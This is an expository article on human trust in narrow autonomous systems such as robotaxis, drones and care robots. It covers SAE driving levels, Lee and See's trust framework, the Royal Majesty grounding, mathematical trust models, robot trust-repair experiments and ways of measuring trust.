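# Trust in Non-General Autonomous Systems: Vehicles, Drones, Care Robots and Smart Homes

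## What these systems are and what it means to trust them

A non-general autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without step-by-step human direction, but only within a limited task and setting. The most familiar kind is road vehicles, such as Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers around parts of several American cities with nobody at the wheel. A utility company can send a drone along a power line on a programmed route, and it holds its height and heading in the wind while it photographs the pylons. Care robots work in nursing homes and private flats, where one might remind an older person to take tablets and alert a relative after a fall. A smart home spreads the control through a building, as when a heating system learns when a household is usually out and lets the rooms cool.

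None of these machines has the broad abilities that people mean by general AI. A robotaxi cannot fly a drone's route or run a home's heating. Each machine's makers chose its task and setting in advance, and it produces physical or household events, such as a car braking or a door unlocking. This makes trust easier to study than it would be for a machine that could attempt anything. Someone who depends on a robotaxi needs to know whether it drives well on particular streets in particular weather, and evidence can in principle settle that, though people may misread it.

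The word "autonomous" is disputed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the vehicle-industry standard also known as J3016, rejects it on the grounds that some people use it to mean full automation and others any automation, and that it obscures how much a vehicle depends on communication with the outside. The standard also argues that even the most advanced system obeys its users' commands and so does not govern itself. It rejects "self-driving" for similar reasons. Both words are still used outside the standard.

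### The operational design domain

SAE International uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These can include weather, time of day, geographic area, road type and traffic. One example in SAE's standard is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a lorry that carries parts along a set route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. The idea also applies to other machines. A drone is designed to fly in winds up to a certain speed, and a care robot may need level floors.

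A system has one domain, however many conditions define it, and it works as designed only while all of them hold. A system built for freeways in dry weather is outside its domain in heavy rain, even on a freeway. It can be hard for someone in the car to tell when the system is about to leave its domain. SAE International describes a highway system that needs visible lane lines. The system can handle a short stretch of faded lines by using its map and following the car ahead, but on a longer stretch it prompts the human to take over. The two stretches may look much alike to the human at first.

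Makers sometimes set a system's domain based on their revenue plans or the risk they are willing to accept, rather than the limits of the technology, so a narrow domain does not prove that the system would fail outside it.

### The driving levels

J3016 also sorts driving systems into six levels according to which tasks the driver performs and which the system performs. The tasks are steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, and handling the situation when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

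| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Coping with failure | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, when asked | Limited |
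| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver. The driver has to watch the road, because the system can recognise only some of what happens on it. The driver also has to judge whether the system is handling the conditions, decide whether to have it on, and take over at once when necessary. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, gives the example of traffic jam assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring in slow freeway traffic. The driver must be ready to take control with or without warning.

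At Level 4, everyone in the car is a passenger with no driving duties, and may sleep. If a part fails or the car reaches the limit of its operating domain, the system itself has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, off the road if possible. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, places Waymo's cars at this level. Level 3 is more awkward for people, who may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive when the system alerts them.

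The standard illustrates both levels with the same example, in which a brake caliper malfunctions in stop-and-go traffic and the car pulls to the left. At Level 2, the driver has to notice the pull and either correct it or switch the system off. At Level 4, the system has to detect the pull, correct the car's position and keep driving at reduced capacity until it can stop. A Level 2 system also disengages as soon as the driver asks, while a Level 4 system may delay.

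Commercial descriptions may not make this division clear. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is bringing MB.Drive Assist Pro, a "point-to-point" advanced driver-assistance system, to selected Californian cities from December 2026. SAE International considers "advanced driver-assistance system" too broad for technical use because it also covers collision warnings and emergency braking. "Point-to-point" describes the trip but does not specify who must watch the road. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that levels apply to features, not vehicles. One car could offer Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in a car park, so the driver has to know which is on.

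A vehicle's automation level describes how the driving is divided between the person and the machine, and SAE International warns against reading a higher level as a sign of greater safety. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it, because it records their design intent. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have fitted the Level 4 description for decades, helped by physical barriers that keep everything else out of the way. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver under the standard's definitions. Crash records and certification are needed to judge how well the machine does its share.

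### From belief to behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and it is separate from the system's trustworthiness, which is what people can in fact depend on it to do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This definition doesn't apply when a person does not depend on the machine for anything, so some of the opinions that polls collect from people who have never encountered a robotaxi are weaker than trust.

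Some psychologists defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to be vulnerable, and a few as the risky act itself. Lee and See organized these definitions using a framework from Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs inform an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is the attitude, and reliance, which means letting the system do the task, is the behaviour.

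How often drivers engage an automated system is a poor measure of how much they trust it. For example, a driver whose Level 2 car has kept its lane on the same freeway for six months may believe that it rarely drifts. That belief, with some feeling mixed in, leads to the attitude that the car will help get her home safely, and she intends to switch the system on tonight. But the merging traffic is so dense that she has no chance to engage it and steers the whole way herself. She did not rely on the system, even though her trust in it stayed high. A person may also rely on a machine out of self-doubt as much as trust, since Lee and See report that operators with little confidence in their own skill are more inclined to hand over to an automatic controller.

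Researchers still confuse belief with attitude when describing trust. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises Lee and See's trust as a belief and, one sentence later, as an attitude. The difference matters for anyone trying to correct misplaced trust. New facts can change a belief, but they may not be enough to change an attitude, which carries emotion. Lee and See argue that emotion influences people's analysis of a machine more than the analysis influences the emotion.

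An older doubt is whether anyone can trust a machine, since loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people and a machine has neither. Lee and See accept that machines lack intentions, but reply that automation embodies its designers' purposes and that people readily attribute motives to machines, especially machines that talk. They also note that two people can each be aware of the other's trust, whereas an automatic controller isn't aware of its operator's. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more likely to hand over to the supposed human, but no such effect appeared with the machine. Trust also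 predicted handing over more strongly for the machine. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but keep all of it when they delegate to a device.

### Too much trust and too little

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Lee and See also use the term resolution for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a driver trusts an excellent lane-keeping system and a mediocre one almost equally, that trust has poor resolution.

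Misuse and disuse, terms that Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley, describe behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would help. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but trust does not fully determine reliance.

Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995. According to *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the shipping line, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, and it stopped correcting for wind and current. The next evening the ship, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about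 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See say the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, but the times in the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) show that it drifted for more than 33.

The officers had several chances to find out. Early that evening the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not identify it by eye because of the glare of the setting sun, and he assumed it was the right one. It was probably another buoy, which marked a shoal. The second officer, who took over at eight, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. When lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.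 The bridge also had a separate radio navigation receiver, but he told the NTSB that he did not normally check the GPS against it.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes. It also blamed the company's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction. The officers' trust was reasonable at first. The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found it in perfect order, and a working GPS receiver of that kind was accurate to within 100 metres. By one o'clock the system was far less trustworthy than it had been at noon, but the officers still trusted it as much. Investigators found that they knew too little about the dead-reckoning mode, so in Lee and See's terms the problem started with a false belief.

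Disuse attracts less notice because an unused machine doesn't cause accidents. Lee and See take their example from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, in which some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the equipment's potential benefits. Lee and See don't quantify that loss. Zuboff visited three pulp mills for the book, according to Management Today's *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988). She also quotes a process operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and a furnace by the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable "being away from these sights and smells". The operator had reason to be uneasy, because computer control had removed the cues he or she used to understand the plant. Whether rejecting a controller counts as disuse depends on how good the controller is, since an operator who rejects a bad one has judged correctly.

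### Whose trust, and how much of it

Lee and See's chain best fits operators such as the ship's officers and the mill workers, who had controls and some training. Other people have less control over the machines they depend on. A robotaxi passenger decides whether to get in, and after that can do little except ask the car to stop. A relative or manager may have chosen the robot for a patient or care-home resident, who may rely on it daily without trusting it. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing relies on the approaching car to brake, perhaps without knowing that it has no driver. Regulators rely mostly on documents and test results to decide, on other people's behalf, whether a machine is fit to depend on.

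These people also depend on one another's judgement. A passenger in a Level 2 car needs the driver to trust the system the right amount. In 2004, Lee and See used the term "meta trust" for confidence in someone else's calibration within teams that share control of a machine. They considered the area unexplored.

More trust is a poor goal for any of these systems. If a campaign raises trust and the machine stays the same, some people who trusted it too little will come to trust it the right amount, and others will come to trust it too much. Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". Beltrão and colleagues apply this idea to a questionnaire on trust in technology, which 711 people answered about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payment. They treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust and moderate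 to high trust as healthy. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the respondents had only watched short videos about the systems, and people should have little trust in a machine that works badly. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes give better results than a more capable one, because people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

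## How trust forms, grows and breaks

### What trust rests on

Lee and See identify three bases of trust in a machine: performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it and whether someone is using it as they intended). An older man may trust a robot that reminds him to take his tablets because it has reminded him on time every morning for a month, because his daughter has explained that it reads the times from the pharmacy's schedule, or because he knows that its makers built it for this job. The matching qualities in a person are ability, integrity and benevolence.

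People also infer one basis of trust from another. A month of punctual reminders suggests that the mechanism is sound, and knowing the mechanism helps the man guess how the robot will behave during a power cut. Trust suffers when the bases contradict each other, and it tends to be volatile when it rests on only one. If the man knows only the robot's record, a missed reminder removes his only reason to trust it, but if he also knows that the robot needs the internet, he can attribute the failure to the router.

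Trust between people often starts with predictable behaviour and ends in something like faith. Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, expected trust in automation to develop in the same order, but a later experiment by Muir and Moray found the opposite. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith in it and only later judged its dependability and predictability. Lee and See conclude that the order depends on which information people get first. A first-time robotaxi passenger, for example, knows what the car is for but has no earlier rides to judge it by.

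Lee and See describe analytic, analogical and affective routes from this information to trust. On the analytic route, people weigh evidence, for example by counting how often a car drifts. On the analogical route, they rely on categories, rules and reputation. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues, people responded more slowly to warnings when some were false alarms, but a rumour that understated how common false alarms were counteracted the delay. On the affective route, people respond to their emotions. Lee and See cite a gambling experiment in which healthy participants showed a stress response in their skin, and began to avoid the risky choices, before they could identify those choices as risky. Lee and See argue that analytic accounts are useful for working out how much trust a machine merits but may not describe how trust develops. The mathematical models below are mostly analytic.

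### What people bring and what they learn

Some trust exists before a person uses the machine. Hoff and Bashir proposed a model in 2015 that separates dispositional, situational and learned trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), by researchers at BMW and several European universities, applies this model to driving. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust is a person's trust at a particular moment, such as while the car overtakes in heavy rain. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of the system, and some of it forms before the first drive, through the news, friends or the owner's manual.

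People who tend to trust are not necessarily careless. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using, but say this needs more research.

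*Trust in automated vehicles* uses a road study by Beggiato and colleagues to show how drivers learn to trust a system. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant part of the manual and then drove a set route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell substantially. They forgot limitations that they had read about but did not encounter on the road. Trust can therefore stabilise while a driver's knowledge of the system's limitations gets worse. For this reason, the paper measures experience by the number of different situations a driver has encountered, not by time or distance.

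The paper also criticises Hoff and Bashir for not separating situational from learned trust clearly enough. For example, when a car overtakes on a wet road, the driver's trust is tested at that moment, and she also learns something about the car. The paper proposes separating the expectations people form before use from how they calibrate their trust during use.

### Which influences matter most

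*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) pooled 164 comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Across all factors, the average difference in trust was 0.48 standard deviations and the average correlation with trust was 0.34, both medium-sized effects.

| Type of factor | Average difference (standard deviations) | Average correlation |
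|---|---|---|
| Human-related | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Automation-related | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Environmental | Too few results | Too few results |

In the comparisons, the person and the machine mattered about equally. In the correlations, the machine mattered much more. Its characteristics had a correlation of 0.41 with trust, which corresponds to about 17% of the variation, while the person's had a correlation of 0.16, or about 3%. Overall, the results suggest that the machine's characteristics are the main influence. However, effect sizes also depend on how much experimenters vary a factor, so a study that compares an excellent machine with a terrible one will show a large effect of reliability. The lack of results on the environment is a serious gap for machines whose competence depends on weather, traffic and place.

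The literature on trust between people is much larger. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) narrowed 5,048 documents to 338 studies with 2,185 effect sizes. In the experimental studies, the best predictors of how trustworthy people found someone were that person's reputation and how close the two people were. Hancock and colleagues also apply their theory to robots and driverless vehicles, but this extension is a hypothesis because they included only studies of trust in other people. Reputation probably matters for machines too, given the effect of the false rumour about alarms, but it is harder to say what closeness to a robotaxi would mean.

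### How trust carries over from one moment to the next

Many studies measure trust once, at the end of an experiment. Lee and Moray took repeated ratings in 1992 from people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, and they fitted a time-series model to the ratings. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives it in this form:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

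Here t is the trial number, and φ₁ is the share of trust that carries over from the previous trial. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, φ₂ and φ₃ adjust for performance and faults on the previous trial, and a(t) is random variation. If φ₁ were 0.6, 60% of a random dip in trust would remain after one trial, 36% after two and about 8% after five. A fault can therefore continue to lower trust after the plant is working again.

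The ratings may exaggerate the link between trust and performance. Participants were instructed to assess "the plant's performance" on its predictability and dependability, and on their faith and trust in it. The 2024 paper suggests that this wording may have led them to tie trust to performance and disregard other influences.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the same kind of plant. In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. In the second, a time-series model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used three automatic controllers. Besides trust, the model needed the operators' confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases, which the third experiment linked to their general attitudes toward automation. Operators also checked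 the automation more often when they distrusted it.

An operator can check a machine only if its work is visible. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, included this condition in a model in which trust moves part of the way toward the operator's current belief about the machine at each step. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working even while ignoring its information, but someone who sorts papers by hand learns nothing about the photocopier's automatic sorter. In the model, a belief drifts back toward its starting value without new information. A driver who switches off lane centring after a fright and leaves it off won't experience any later improvements to the software, and if she doubted the system from the beginning, her trust may stay low indefinitely.

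### Twenty successes and a failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Each success by the machine adds an amount wˢ to α, and each failure adds an amount wᶠ to β. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

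Trust = α / (α + β)

As an example, let α and β both start at 2, so that trust begins at 0.5, and let each success add 1 and each failure add 2.5. Guo and Yang use the same ratio of 2.5 in one of their illustrations. Suppose the machine succeeds twenty times, fails once and then goes back to succeeding.

| Stage | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first task | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
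| After 1 success | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After the failure | 22 | 4.5 | 0.83 |
| After 10 more successes | 32 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| After 28 more successes | 50 | 4.5 | 0.92 |

The first success raises trust by 0.10 and the twentieth by less than 0.004. The failure then lowers it by almost 0.09. Full recovery takes 28 successes, more than it took to build the trust.

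This fits the common finding that failures lower trust more than successes raise it, but the extra weight on failures is only part of the reason. If a failure also added just 1, trust would fall from 0.92 to 0.88 and take 11 successes to recover, and the failure would still lower trust eleven times as much as one more success would have raised it. This is because trust near the top of the scale has much more room to fall than to rise. A sharper reaction to failure therefore does not by itself prove that people give bad news more weight. However, Guo and Yang estimated the two weights separately and found that failures did weigh more for most of their participants.

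Guo and Yang's data came from an experiment in which 39 people each supervised four simulated drones over 100 trials. The drones searched for threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and the participants rated their trust after every trial. To test the model, Guo and Yang left out one person at a time, gave the model that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards, and predicted the rest. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model. The error grew to 0.085 with only every 25th rating, so the model's accuracy depends partly on how often people rate their trust.

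The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang used the term "Bayesian decision makers" for people whose trust followed the model. They also found "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust.

The weights also determine where trust settles. If the machine's reliability is r, predicted trust approaches r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ). With the weights in the example, trust settles at 0.78 for a machine that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.48 for one that succeeds 70% of the time. People who weigh failures more heavily than successes would therefore undertrust a machine however long they watched it. This conclusion assumes that a trust rating of 0.78 means an expected success rate of 78%, but the participants may not have meant that.

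The model does not account for the order or severity of events. A failure followed by twenty successes gives the same 0.83 as twenty successes followed by a failure, and a robotaxi that hesitates at a junction would add as much to β as one that hits a cyclist. Later failures also have less effect. After 200 successes, the failure in the example would lower trust by only about 0.01, which is hard to believe if the failure is a serious crash.

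*Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (Wen and Mounir, 2025) addresses part of this by adding forgetting and drift, so that trust can fall or recover as conditions change. The model also identifies thresholds at which trust is too high and a car might issue an alert. Wen and Mounir tested it on simulated drivers, which can show that the equations produce plausible curves but not that real drivers follow them. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to people who learn about a robot from a teammate. Each person compares the teammate's reported trust with their own and adjusts their own in response. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, so it would not cover the false rumour about alarms.

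### Repairing trust after a failure

In all these models, trust recovers because the machine starts working again. Designers have also tried to speed up recovery by programming robots to apologise, explain, promise to do better or deny responsibility. Esterwood and Robert pooled data on 3,763 participants from 22 experiments that compared such strategies with no repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

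How much trust an explanation restores depends on the reason for the failure. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robotic partner led participants into a hazard, then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error restored every measured aspect of trustworthiness. Admitting a choice restored belief in the partner's ability but not in its integrity or benevolence. The results were the same for human and robotic partners. In Lee and See's terms, the choice had damaged the purpose basis of trust, which evidence of competence did not repair.

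*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust before and after a scripted failure and an apology. The apology partly restored trust, but it improved people's feelings about the communication more than their belief in the robot's competence. This seems sensible, since the apology gave them no evidence that the robot had become more competent.

Repeated failures make trust harder to repair. Esterwood and Robert also ran an experiment in which a robot made three mistakes and used a repair strategy after each. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), none of the strategies had fully repaired trustworthiness by the end. *When Robots Say No* (2025) raises the possibility that the next mistake came before trust had time to recover. Promises carry a particular risk if the robot fails again. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did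 It Again (But I Know It)*, cite one experiment in which a promise restored more trust than an explanation, and another in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that did not respond.

In an experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, 54 people solved six picture puzzles with a robot arm. The arm failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or carrying on with nothing in its gripper. Some participants saw the same failure three times, and others saw each failure once. Varied failures reduced trust and perceived intelligence more than repeated ones did, perhaps because a familiar fault is easier to anticipate. The Beta model cannot represent this difference because three failures of any kind add the same amount to β.

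The researchers also varied whether the robot ignored its failure, apologised that something might have gone wrong, or named the problem and apologised. Participants rated both apologetic robots above the one that ignored its failure. The robot that named the problem also corrected its misplaced and dropped pieces, so its ratings reflect those corrections as well as the apology. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite other research in which robots that fixed their own mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing.

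*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared several strategies for repairing trust with the effect of the robot succeeding again. The researchers kept data from 16 people, who each completed 60 trials of a simulated hospital task online. In each trial, they could let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own, and after a failure it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers used a hidden Markov model, a method for inferring an unseen state (here, high or low trust) from people's behavior, to estimate how likely each event was to preserve high trust or restore it when it was low.

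| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |

A single success restored trust twice as often as the best message. The long explanation's advantage may not come from its length, because people who received it also learned that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it. The estimates are uncertain because, even if all 16 participants had sent the robot out every time, each message would have followed only about 60 failures. Every failure was also followed by a message, so there was no comparison with giving no message.

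Results on denial vary the most between experiments. Denial best preserved high trust in the delivery task, and *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denial, justifications and promises all worked. But in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which it sometimes did worse than no repair. The difference may depend on whether people can check the claim. The delivery robot blamed wrong room information or an absent recipient, and participants could not check whether this was true. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

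The scoring in their experiment raises a further problem for trust repair. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a delivery in which the participant steered the robot earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average, less than half of what steering it earned. The researchers had told participants to maximise their score, yet in the high-trust state people sent the robot on every simple delivery and on 91% of the complex ones. Some may have been willing to give up points to save effort. By the experiment's scoring, however, they trusted the robot too much, and the messages that preserved their trust kept them choosing the lower-scoring option.

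## How trust and its calibration are measured

Guo and Yang asked people to rate their trust in the drones after every trial, whereas Mangalindan and colleagues inferred trust in the delivery robot from whether people sent it out. The two methods can produce different results for the same person. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies thirty measures in the literature and sorts them into self-reports, behaviour and physiology, which includes gaze tracking.

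### Questionnaires

The most cited questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven items express trust (for example, that the system is dependable) and five express distrust (for example, that it is deceptive). People rate each item on a seven-point scale. Jian and colleagues found that people who scored high on trust scored low on distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

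In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and tested whether trust and distrust belong on a single scale. A single scale fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate. Combining them into one score can hide mixed feelings. Suppose a driver finds her car dependable but also suspects it of misleading her, and answers 6 to every item. Once the distrust items are reverse-scored, her average is 4.3, close to the 4.0 of a driver with no opinion who answers 4 throughout. However, the five distrust items are also the only negatively worded ones, so some of the separation between trust and distrust may come from how people respond to negative wording.

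Later scales differ in what they measure. The Trust in Automated Systems Test has nine items on how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. The 19-item Trust in Automation scale adds familiarity and the developers' intentions. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust includes moral qualities and lets people skip questions that don't make sense for the machine. Kohn and colleagues classify the Trust in Automated Systems Test as a measure of perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. In Lee and See's terms, it measures beliefs rather than the attitude based on them, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things.

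Researchers use homemade scales more than any of these, and many consist of one question. A single question reveals little about a person's reasons, but researchers can repeat it while the machine is running. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, asked 40 people in a driving simulator "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times in each 15-minute drive. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* points out that memory errors and the outcome can affect ratings people give afterwards.

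A study's conclusion can depend on when it measures trust. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on whether early or late failures damage trust more. One used a questionnaire at the end and found that late failures did more damage, perhaps because they were fresh in people's minds. The other added up changes in trust during the task and found the opposite, perhaps because the task ended before people could recover from a late failure. Ebinger and colleagues compared trust ratings from just before and just after each failure. Trust fell by 31% after early failures and 35% after late ones, but the difference was not significant.

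### Behaviour

Researchers can also record what people do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, recommend five measures for aviation: how often operators follow the automation's recommendations, hand it tasks they could do themselves, override it, or leave it alone even when it makes mistakes, and how quickly they respond to its alerts. In cars with driving automation, the usual measure is how often the driver takes over. A computer can log all of this without interrupting the operator or driver.

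When a person agrees with a machine, it is hard to tell whether they relied on it, because they might have reached the same answer alone. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, then showed them the automation's answer and let them change their own. The researchers looked only at cases where the two answers differed and counted how often people switched. This method is difficult to use on the road, because a driver who lets the car brake leaves no record of what she would have done.

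The same action can also come from different attitudes. Ranes and colleagues gave 17 US Army aviators four simultaneous tasks in a simulation and let them hand any task to automation. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their scores on Jian's checklist after each trial predicted how long they left it on. They handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other tasks, and they accepted more of the system's prompts when their workload was high. The automation was either 70% or 90% reliable, which made no detectable difference to how much they used it. With 17 people and five-minute trials, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of either trust or reliability.

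Some people who depend on a machine have almost no behaviour to record. A robotaxi passenger who sits quietly may be relaxed or terrified.

### Gaze and physiology

People who trust a machine tend to watch it less, so researchers measure trust by tracking their eyes. Ebinger and colleagues simulated Level 3 automation and gave drivers a tablet with YouTube videos to watch. The first drive was in sunshine. During the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed half their pay depended on their performance.

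| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time on the video | 42% | 27% |

All three measures changed as theory predicts. Everyone did the low-risk drive first, and because practice usually raises trust, this order probably reduced the effect. The measures diverged after the automation failed on a third drive. Drivers watched the road more during the failure and soon went back to their videos, but their trust ratings took longer to recover.

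Gaze may reflect only one basis of trust. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* and found that people looked at the automated task less when they trusted the automation's performance more, but found no such link for trust based on process or purpose. People also look away because they are busy. In one experiment described in Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), people under a heavier workload watched the automation less even though they trusted it less.

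Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The average only weakly supports that suggestion because it comes from just three correlations in two papers, with samples of 35 and 6 people.

Heart rate and skin conductance can be recorded continuously, but they measure arousal. A passenger's heart may race because she distrusts the car or because the road runs along a cliff. Ranes and colleagues excluded these measures from their analysis because they considered them closer to stress than to trust. Other researchers combine several signals. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a driving-simulator dataset, pairs gaze and facial emotion with 17 trust ratings per person over two drives. It treats the ratings as ground truth, so a model trained on it to estimate trust will reproduce any flaws in them.

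### Calibration, resolution and specificity

To judge whether someone's trust is appropriate, a researcher has to compare it with what the machine can do. Lee and See divide this comparison into calibration, resolution and specificity. Trust can be right on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose three drones complete 50%, 70% and 90% of their deliveries, and a customer expects them to complete 68%, 70% and 72%. Her average expectation is right, but her expectations span only 4 points while the drones' success rates span 40, so she overtrusts the worst drone and undertrusts the best.

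Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a driver trusts each function or mode according to its capability. She might trust her car to stay in lane but not to notice a stopped lorry. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes from moment to moment as capability changes. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* lacked temporal specificity, since their trust stayed the same after the GPS cable separated. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator showed more of it.

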